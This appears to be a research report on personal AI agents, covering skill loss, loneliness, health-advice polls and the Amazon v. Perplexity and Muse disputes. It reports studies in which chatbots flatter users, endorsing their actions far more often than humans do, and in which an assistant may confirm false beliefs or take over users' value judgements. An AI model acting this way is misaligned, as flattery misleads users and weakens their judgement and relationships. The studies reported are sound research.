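The first experiment's estimate of the harm is probably too high. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 people with it, because weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before anyone got access to the AI. The gap between the groups in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

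The people with AI had probably practised less or got used to instant answers, rather than forgotten how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder and they ask for help sooner the next time. But participants had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. The researchers also tested them immediately, so the effect might have worn off later that day.

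In the second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for people who asked for hints. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who had the AI and said they never used it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for people who were never offered it. An AI they didn't use can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The same may be partly true of the people who asked for hints, which would explain some of their lead over those who asked for answers.

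*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also found that people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. How much of the reasoning they had still done themselves predicted their later performance better than how often they had asked for help. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the AI was removed and a modest benefit for less educated participants, though it only asked them about the task they had just finished.

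*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a wider set of trials with equally mixed results. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and didn't finish significantly faster. But in a trial with 968 people who practised empathic conversation while an AI commented on their attempts, most measures of their skill improved by about one standard deviation. The effect seems to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. Fan nonetheless concludes that the evidence doesn't show whether AI improves or weakens skills across whole populations.

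These people were mostly learning something new. The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy. After some clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several reasons for doubt: the study included only 19 doctors, the patients before and after were different, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

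A better test would give teams such a tool in random order, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes for AI that helps people check work. Researchers could then compare people who have had the tool for a year with people who have just got it, on the same date and with similar cases.

People can also lose confidence without losing ability. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a young adult reported feeling almost helpless at times without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn new things without one. With personal agents, this may be a more common problem than lost ability. For example, someone who hasn't phoned an insurer for three years still knows how to, but may dread it more.

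### Loneliness and attachment

The best-known study of chatbots and loneliness comes from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

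People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, saw less of other people, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. These patterns held after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier scores. But the researchers assigned only the voice and the topic, and participants chose how much time to spend beyond the daily minimum. Somebody having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more for that reason, and a questionnaire from the start of the month can't rule this out.

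The randomised part of the study found much less. The March 2025 version reported small differences between the groups, such as less loneliness with voice than with text, but *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the study as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the team's preregistered research questions, which were about voice and topic, so the study's most famous result isn't the one it was designed to test. Because everyone in the study used a chatbot, it can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

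*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) addresses both problems with an experiment that randomly assigned some people to stop using AI for a while. They became less lonely than the comparison group. The difference remained two weeks after they could use AI again, among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey. This is better evidence that AI use itself can make people lonelier, although participants knew they had stopped using AI and may have expected to feel better.

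People can grow more attached to a chatbot even as they enjoy it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking in how they acted. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Yet people with warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. The warmth had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

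Kirk and colleagues classed 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependence because they grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. Some of these participants had used cold versions, so the warm versions don't account for all of the cases. The warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people compared with the cold ones. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, there was one extra case for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold version.

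Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, which is mildly reassuring because a personal agent needs a memory. Reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot and acting on its advice. Warm versions raised it by about 3 points over cold ones, while emotional topics raised it by about 9 points over political ones. Even a businesslike agent could therefore become someone's main confidant if they bring it their troubles.

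A month is a short time to study a product that people may use for decades. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained use predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and people who choose an AI companion may differ from people who want help with errands.

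### An agent that takes your side

Users tend to like an agent that says they are right, even when they aren't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than people whose chatbot didn't, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

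This comparison shows that a flattering chatbot can be worse than a franker one, but it doesn't show that people would judge better without any chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included people who had no chatbot. Its 1,500 participants made decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. They said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding.

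The chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their leanings on average and brought opposing choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the opposite. In tasks with a right answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A more flattering version moved people less, but their choices were still no more extreme than those of people without a chatbot.

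An adviser who gives you five reasons for your plan and three against may still tell you something you hadn't considered. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The agent of the woman with low haemoglobin can add facts when she asks it to compare clinics, but it has only her account when she asks who was right in a quarrel with her sister.

In a three-week experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot. By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the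 neutral one. But they spent just as much time with others, so the experiment found no sign within three weeks of the withdrawal that Brandtzaeg fears when he writes of "AI individualism".

Providers have a commercial reason to keep their agents agreeable. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 55 percent chose the agreeable chatbot, often because they felt it understood them best. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective chatbot at 3.66 out of 5 on respect and a very flattering one at 4.47. This preference seems to have a limit, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Competition for users may therefore keep flattery near its current level.

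### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Experiments show what a chatbot can do to people, but not how often it happens. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. It describes people as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

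A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated three risks in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe: that Claude might confirm a false belief, make a moral judgement on the user's behalf, or take over decisions and actions that depend on the user's values. The larger model also rated four warning signs: treating the AI as an authority, attachment, reliance and vulnerability. Severe reliance meant that the user couldn't function without the AI. Some of these users asked whether they should shower or eat first.

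Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false belief, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent). The other two severe risks were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

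In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, so a provider that relies on ratings will miss mistakes that users haven't noticed.

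These figures count conversations, not people. If severe risks of false belief were spread at random, someone with 500 conversations a year would have a 32 percent chance of at least one. It's more likely that a small number of troubled users account for many of the cases and most people never have one. Sharma and colleagues couldn't check this because they examined each conversation separately. They also mostly measured the potential for harm, since they couldn't see what people did afterwards. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale it could still have confused mild cases with moderate ones.

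The scale would be hard to apply to personal agents. A user reaches the severe level for actions by outsourcing many decisions and actions in different parts of life. A contented Muse user could come close to that level just by using the product as Zuckerberg intends.

### The case for relying on an agent

People already rely on experts and tools in many ways without harm. They take a doctor's advice, follow a map's directions and sign tax returns that an accountant has prepared. Sharma and colleagues accept that losing a skill doesn't always disempower people, and give the example of someone who can't navigate by the stars but has GPS.

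*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that delegation can be harmless if the delegate is reliable and people seldom need the lost skill for anything important. The fraction experiments met neither condition, because participants lost access to the AI just before the test. By this standard, the woman with low haemoglobin can safely forget how to fill in a clinic's forms, but she still needs to know how to spot a dangerous delay.

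Delegation lets some people do more. A blind man whose agent can complete a clinic's inaccessible form no longer has to tell his daughter about his symptoms to get an appointment. A woman who looks after a father with dementia might get an evening to herself. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a woman said she took her medication considerably more regularly with an AI companion to nudge her. Any of them might say they couldn't manage without the AI, but many wheelchair users could say the same of their wheelchairs, and few people would call that dependence harmful.

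The comparison with doctors and accountants has limits, because an agent's provider may owe its users no duty of loyalty. When an accountant retires, another can take over the files, but a provider may not let users move what the agent has learned. The provider can also change or withdraw the agent. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that such changes may affect users of AI companions differently, depending on the person and on how the provider makes the change.

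The evidence on chatbots may also be a poor guide to agents that run a person's affairs. Booking an appointment takes little conversation, so these agents might cause less emotional attachment, but they could cause more loss of skill because the user may never see the steps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that users may come to rely on an agent's judgement and actions as it routinely acts on its own initiative. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults, people were willing to let AI do much of a task but wanted to keep oversight or the final decision. After a year of good bookings, though, users may approve the agent's choices without considering them.

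Several facts about a user would help to tell helpful reliance from harmful reliance:

| What to find out | Suggests helpful reliance | Suggests harmful reliance |
|---|---|---|
| What happens during an outage | The user copes, or knows whom to call | The user misses medicines or appointments |
| Whether the user can still catch a dangerous mistake | As often as before they had the agent | Less often than before |
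| Where the saved time goes | To people and activities the user values | Mostly to more time with the agent |
| How the user feels about the agent over time | They value it as much as they use it | They use it more while valuing it less |
| What happens when moving to a rival is easy | Most users stay anyway | Many users leave at once |

Researchers could separate the agent's effects from users' earlier troubles by randomly giving some people an agent now and others the same agent a year later. Just before the second group gets theirs, both groups could do a few practice errands without help and review some bookings with planted errors, such as a routine visit booked for an urgent problem. If the first group is slower at the errands but just as good at catching the errors, they have probably lost little that they need.

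## Usage records and surveys: who uses personal agents and who is left out

Companies' usage records and opinion polls can show who chooses to use AI systems and what for, which experiments can't because they assign people to use an AI system or go without it. Most of the evidence from these records and polls comes from the United States, and most of it is about people asking AI questions rather than delegating tasks to it.

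### Counting users

In January 2026, OpenAI said that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, based on conversations with identifying details removed. In July it put the number at more than 300 million. The two figures are a poor guide to how fast use is growing, because OpenAI evidently doesn't update the count regularly. It was still using the January figure on 18 June, five weeks before it published the higher one.

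OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) also reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health care on a given day. About 200 million, a quarter of its 800 million regular users, do so in a given week. The people who ask in a given week therefore do so on an average of about 1.4 days (40 × 7 / 200). At most 7 percent of them could be asking every day, even if all the others asked on only one day.

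These counts don't distinguish between someone who asks about fibre in bread and someone who asks about chest pain. They also don't show whether the answer was right or what the person did next. Many of the same people are counted every week, so the weekly figures can't be added together to get a total number of users. OpenAI's July announcement did not include the number of people who had connected their medical records, which would be a better measure of personal agent use.

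Meta's figures for Muse are more relevant here because Muse acts on its users' behalf. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by 21 October, six weeks after its launch. That is about 3 percent of adults in the two countries. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the same announcement, adds that more than a quarter of "engaged" users had bought something through Muse, and that many connected it to their email or calendar.

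Not everyone who sets up an agent keeps using it. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites an outside firm's estimate that 30 percent of American users were still using it after seven days. The same firm estimated that Meta spent 39 percent of its October advertising budget on Muse, so many people may have tried it out of curiosity. Because users mostly shopped with it, Muse's early popularity is weak evidence that people would let it arrange their medical care.

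### How many Americans ask AI about health

Four national polls asked about this between October 2025 and June 2026. The Pew Research Center ran two of them. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* covers the October poll, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports the June poll. Gallup ran another for the non-profit West Health, described in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese). KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, ran the other.

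| Poll | People asked | What counted as use | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2025 | 5,111 | Getting health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Gallup, October to December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Having used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | 1,343 | Having done so in the past year | 32% |
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever using chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

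The wording of the polls may explain most of this table's apparent rise of half in eight months. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* reports that 59 percent of people in the October poll never got health information from chatbots, so about 41 percent did so at least rarely, more than the 34 percent in June. According to the questionnaire that Pew Research Center (2026) published, the June poll put its health questions only to people who had first said they used chatbots. This probably left out some who read AI answers in a search engine without thinking of them as a chatbot's.

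In OpenAI's own survey, a much higher share, three in five American adults, said they had used AI for health in the past three months. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) explains that OpenAI's report drew on a survey of ChatGPT users. If the figure comes from that survey, it fits the national polls fairly well. In June, 51 percent of adults used chatbots and 34 percent used them for health, which is about two thirds of chatbot users. OpenAI's figure is plausible for its own users but not for all American adults.

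KFF and Pew got nearly the same results on the questions they both asked. About one adult in five uses AI to understand test results, and about one in six uses it to help decide whether to see a doctor. The woman with low haemoglobin is fairly typical, since 28 percent of KFF's AI users said a major reason they used it was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone.

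### When the clinic is shut, far away or too expensive

OpenAI reports that seven in ten of Americans' health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. That share is less striking than it sounds, because questions sent at random times would fall outside those hours 73 percent of the time if clinics close at weekends, and 63 percent if they don't. If people sleep eight hours a night, the expected share drops to 60 or 44 percent. Seven in ten is higher than that, but many people work from 8 to 5 and would ask about any subject in the evening.

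Surveys are a better way to learn people's reasons than usage records. PBS reports that about four in ten recent users in the Gallup poll wanted help outside business hours. They might have faced a long wait even during business hours. A 2025 survey of US cities found that the average wait for a routine family-medicine visit was 23.5 days.

OpenAI also counted health messages from "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital, and found over 580,000 a week during four weeks in late 2025. But its state-by-state numbers for a "sample month" add up to only about 555,000, less than the weekly figure, so one of the two is probably mislabelled. OpenAI also doesn't say how many people live in these places, so we can't tell whether people there ask ChatGPT about health more or less often than city dwellers.

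People also commonly use AI for paperwork. ChatGPT users send between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, comparing plans or disputing bills. OpenAI describes a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease whose insurer refused to pay for a treatment his clinician had recommended. He had ChatGPT find studies and write a review of them, and he won his appeal in arbitration. OpenAI chose this example and hasn't published how many such appeals fail. Still, an insurance dispute is a good task for an agent because the patient eventually learns the outcome.

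The reasons also vary with income and age. In the Gallup poll, 32 percent of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2 percent in households earning $180,000 or more. KFF found that 38 percent of users under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6 percent of those aged 50 and over.

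People without a doctor seem to use whatever health information is free, whether it comes from AI or social media. When KFF asked people in a later poll why they used social media for health information, 17 percent gave cost or the lack of a regular provider as a major reason, close to the shares for AI.

### Who asks and who doesn't

Poorer people have more need of a free substitute for a doctor, but they use one less. The June survey by Kikuchi and colleagues gives the most detailed breakdown:

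| Groups compared | Share who use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Upper, middle and lower income | 48%, 33%, 28% |
| College degree, some college, high school or less | 44%, 34%, 23% |
| Ages 18–29, 30–49, 50–64, 65 and over | 44%, 40%, 32%, 17% |
| Asian, Hispanic, Black and White adults | 56%, 39%, 35%, 29% |

Among KFF's AI users with household incomes under $40,000, 32 percent said a major reason they turned to AI was that they couldn't afford a provider. In Pew's survey, 28 percent of lower-income adults use chatbots for health. If KFF's figure also holds for them, about 9 percent of all lower-income adults turn to AI largely because they can't afford a doctor (32 percent of 28 percent). This estimate is rough because the polls define low income differently, but most people on low incomes clearly aren't yet using a free chatbot to make up for care they can't afford.

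Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* uses KFF's data to show that 40 percent of uninsured adults used AI for health, compared with 31 percent of insured adults. Mental health accounts for much of the difference: 30 percent of uninsured adults used AI for it, compared with 14 percent of insured adults. KFF found no difference for physical health. Uninsured people also tend to be younger, and young people use AI more whether or not they have insurance.

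Pew found similar patterns for chatbot use in general, so the gaps probably have little to do with medicine. Some of the gaps reflect choice. Of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI, 21 percent use it for health, compared with 60 percent of those who are more excited. But an 80-year-old who has never used a chatbot hasn't necessarily decided against it.

The polls are weakest in their coverage of people who don't speak English. The 56 percent for Asian Americans, the highest figure in the table, covers only those who speak English. KFF interviewed people in English and Spanish, but only 75 of its 1,343 interviews were in Spanish, too few for reliable separate results. Someone who speaks only Vietnamese might benefit most from an agent that can phone a clinic in English, but neither poll can show whether such people use one.

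### Trust, and whether people then see a doctor

Users mostly like the health information they get from chatbots. In Pew's June poll, 47 percent of people who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5 percent found it unhelpful. Estimates of trust differ. KFF found that 69 percent of people who had used AI for their physical health trusted it at least a fair amount on health. Gallup found that 33 percent of recent users trusted it, including only 4 percent who trusted it strongly, while 34 percent distrusted it and 33 percent did neither. Much of the gap probably comes from Gallup's middle option, which lukewarm users could choose instead of saying they trusted AI.

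In the Gallup poll, 11 percent of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. The true rate of unsafe advice could be much higher or lower. Bean and colleagues found that people struggle to tell good advice from bad, so some users may have rejected good advice and others may have missed bad advice.

Most people who ask AI about their health still see a professional, including 84 percent of recent users in West Health's survey. KFF asked specifically about following up with a professional after consulting AI and got lower figures, 58 percent for physical health and 42 percent for mental health. Not following up is often reasonable, because many of these questions are about diet or exercise. It would be more worrying among young adults with symptoms. Of all adults under 30, 21 percent had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up, about twice the share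 among older adults.

Gallup's most quoted finding is that 14 percent of recent users had skipped a visit. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the question, which asked whether there was a time when people didn't see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which requires about 100 million recent users, more than a third of American adults. But the same poll found that only a quarter had ever used AI for health. The 2,407 people who were asked the question also made up well over a quarter of the sample. This larger group may include people who had read AI summaries in search results. If the projection used only the quarter who had ever used AI for health, the estimate would be nearer 9 million.

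Both numbers are large, but neither is a count of people harmed. A parent who learns that a child's cold needs no treatment has avoided an unnecessary trip. The woman with low haemoglobin would also answer yes if her agent told her to eat more iron and wait, and she might well describe the advice as helpful. To tell such cases apart, researchers would have to follow people who skipped a visit and compare their later diagnoses with those of similar people who went.

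These polls asked about information and advice, not about letting software make bookings or payments, but their findings on privacy help in interpreting Muse's early success. By March, 13 percent of adults had entered personal medical information such as test results into an AI tool, and KFF found that 65 percent of them were concerned about the privacy of that information. Zuckerberg takes people's readiness to connect their email and calendars to Muse as a sign that they trust its security. KFF's result suggests that people will share sensitive information despite worrying about it if the tool is useful enough.

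### Getting an agent, and getting a good one

The simplest barrier to using personal agents has been where people live. OpenAI's January version of ChatGPT Health excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and the July launch covered only the United States. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced Muse's arrival in the European Union on 7 December, three months after Americans got it.

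Meta also requires Muse users to be at least 18 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*), and OpenAI sets the same limit for connected health data. There are good reasons to keep children's medical records out of a chatbot, but the limit excludes a 17-year-old who manages her own diabetes.

Both products have free versions, so price affects the quality of the agent people get more than whether they can get one. The device matters too. OpenAI launched its health feature on the web and on iPhones, and connecting Apple Health requires an iPhone. Someone with a cheap Android phone could use the website and connect hospital records, but could not add the months of sleep and heart-rate data that an Apple Watch collects.

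Medical records may turn out to be the hardest barrier to overcome, because agents will tend to have the least information about people who have had the least care. OpenAI can draw on records from US hospital systems, One Medical (a chain of clinics with paid membership) and Function Health (which sells laboratory tests by subscription). An agent can compare years of results for someone who pays for regular tests, but it has almost nothing to use for someone who last saw a doctor six years ago. KFF found that a quarter of low-income AI users gave having no regular provider as a major reason for asking AI.

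Users can fix some of this by hand. ChatGPT lets them review their conditions and medicines, remove outdated entries and add family history. But this favours people who know the names of their medicines and can spot a mistake in a list of diagnoses.

Some design choices make agents easier for disabled people to use. For example, OpenAI's January version accepted speech and dictation, which helps people who struggle to type. Pew's published breakdown has no figure for disabled people, so it doesn't show whether the people who might gain most from such help are getting it.

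The evidence is much thinner outside the United States. OpenAI's weekly totals are global, but it hasn't broken them down by country. It does describe a woman in Indonesia who suddenly lost vision, which her family put down to tiredness. Her daughter, a tax professional in San Francisco, described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. The case is encouraging, but the mother had a daughter abroad who could ask ChatGPT for her, a way to measure her blood pressure and a hospital that could admit her.

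People can message Muse in WhatsApp as well as in its own app, which gives it an advantage in reaching poorer countries. Meta says it is building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years and expects to cut the cost of running Muse more than tenfold. That could put an agent on many cheap phones. But to book a visit for someone in rural Sierra Leone, the agent would still need a clinic that takes bookings and a patient record to send there.

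## Court cases and blocked agents: must a service deal with a user's agent?

A personal agent can only book, buy or cancel something if the service lets it. In the United States, no general law requires a shop or clinic to deal with a customer's software. The main court case so far is about the narrower question of whether Amazon can use an anti-hacking law to keep agents out. Amazon has mostly lost on that point, but it can still block agents by other means, and it blocked Muse in September 2026.

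### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity declined to use a label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

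PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's account that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued four days later. Perplexity told Insurance Journal (2025) that users' login details stay on their own devices, and that Amazon was more interested in showing people ads than in making shopping easier.

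Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law that required it to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably succeed and granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply while the case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the data they had collected. She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company had permission from Facebook's users but not from Facebook.

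The injunction never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold about a week later. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw it out. Its decision rests on how Comet carries out a request:

1. The browser on the user's computer asks Amazon for a page and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
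4. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not count. It also rejected the argument that the Assistant had entered on Perplexity's behalf. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court classed the Assistant as a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

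The court was also concerned that, under Amazon's argument, Perplexity's users might have committed a crime by helping it, because the same federal law carries criminal penalties. Courts are supposed to resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused.

Still, the distinction is rather thin. Perplexity's servers determine the clicks, and the user may not be watching. At the hearing in June, according to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. That description seems at least as natural as the court's. The court's reading is easier to defend as caution about a law aimed at hackers than as an account of who is doing the shopping.

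It also doesn't settle who pays for mistakes. In Yao's comparison with independent contractors, the user sets the goal and the company controls the method. A court could hold that the user accessed Amazon and still make Perplexity pay for an unwanted purchase.

### What Amazon can still do

The ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction and two anti-hacking laws. It doesn't require Amazon to let agents in, and the court said that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists other claims that the court left open, such as interference with Amazon's property or its business relationships.

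These claims can succeed where a hacking claim fails. The analytics company hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that this was not hacking. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

Contract claims may also shift the risk to users, because they accepted Amazon's terms. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this problem in comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If the user is the one accessing the site, Amazon might have a claim against the user. Goldman worries that people could face serious legal trouble for failing to check whether every site they visit permits their software. Amazon probably doesn't want to sue its own customers, but it could close their accounts, as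 the booking service Resy has threatened to do.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against what agents might do (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September. It had written in its August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

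Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that its servers did not contact Amazon's store directly. If Amazon can prove that they did, the August ruling loses its main factual basis.

### The block on Muse

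On the weekend of 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon started seeing a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, but Meta had declined. The block matters to many users because they use Muse for shopping more than for anything else. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

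Constantin reports that Amazon objects to Muse over security, privacy and openness. Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would enter the store and that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. It also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, and accuses Muse of scraping account data. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages, so people see products that don't reflect their shopping history.

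Meta said at the launch that Muse can't see users' passwords. This is only a partial answer, because the passwords are still in Meta's cloud and Amazon has to trust Meta's security without having chosen to. Meta did not respond to several news outlets that asked about the block.

The complaint about personalised pages is weaker. Amazon also uses those pages to sell advertising and suggest extra purchases, and some people use an agent to avoid them. Amazon argued similarly in court that Perplexity's Assistant might not pick the best price or product. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges found this harm weak and abstract, and the cybersecurity concerns didn't convince them either.

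Amazon's best argument is about consent. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The same rule would apply to Amazon's own "Buy For Me" feature, which buys from other brands for people using Amazon's app.

Muse may be easier to challenge in court than Comet. Muse browses on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so when it opens a shop's website, Meta's computers contact the shop's directly. The Ninth Circuit noted that such direct contact might change the outcome, and Cooley warns that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk.

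Meta could reply that each virtual machine serves one user and acts on that user's instructions. It could cite the Cablevision case, in which a cable company let customers record television programmes on the company's equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. But that was a copyright case, and an instruction like "find me a good pushchair" leaves the company far more to decide than pressing "record" does. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on Muse or on the amended complaint against Perplexity.

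It would be odd for the law to depend on where an agent runs, since a shop faces about as many visits and the same mistaken orders whether the agent is on a laptop or in a data centre. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to encourage companies to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. Passwords would then be more likely to stay on the user's device. But an agent on a laptop may stop when the owner closes the lid, and somebody whose only computer is a cheap phone might not be able to run one.

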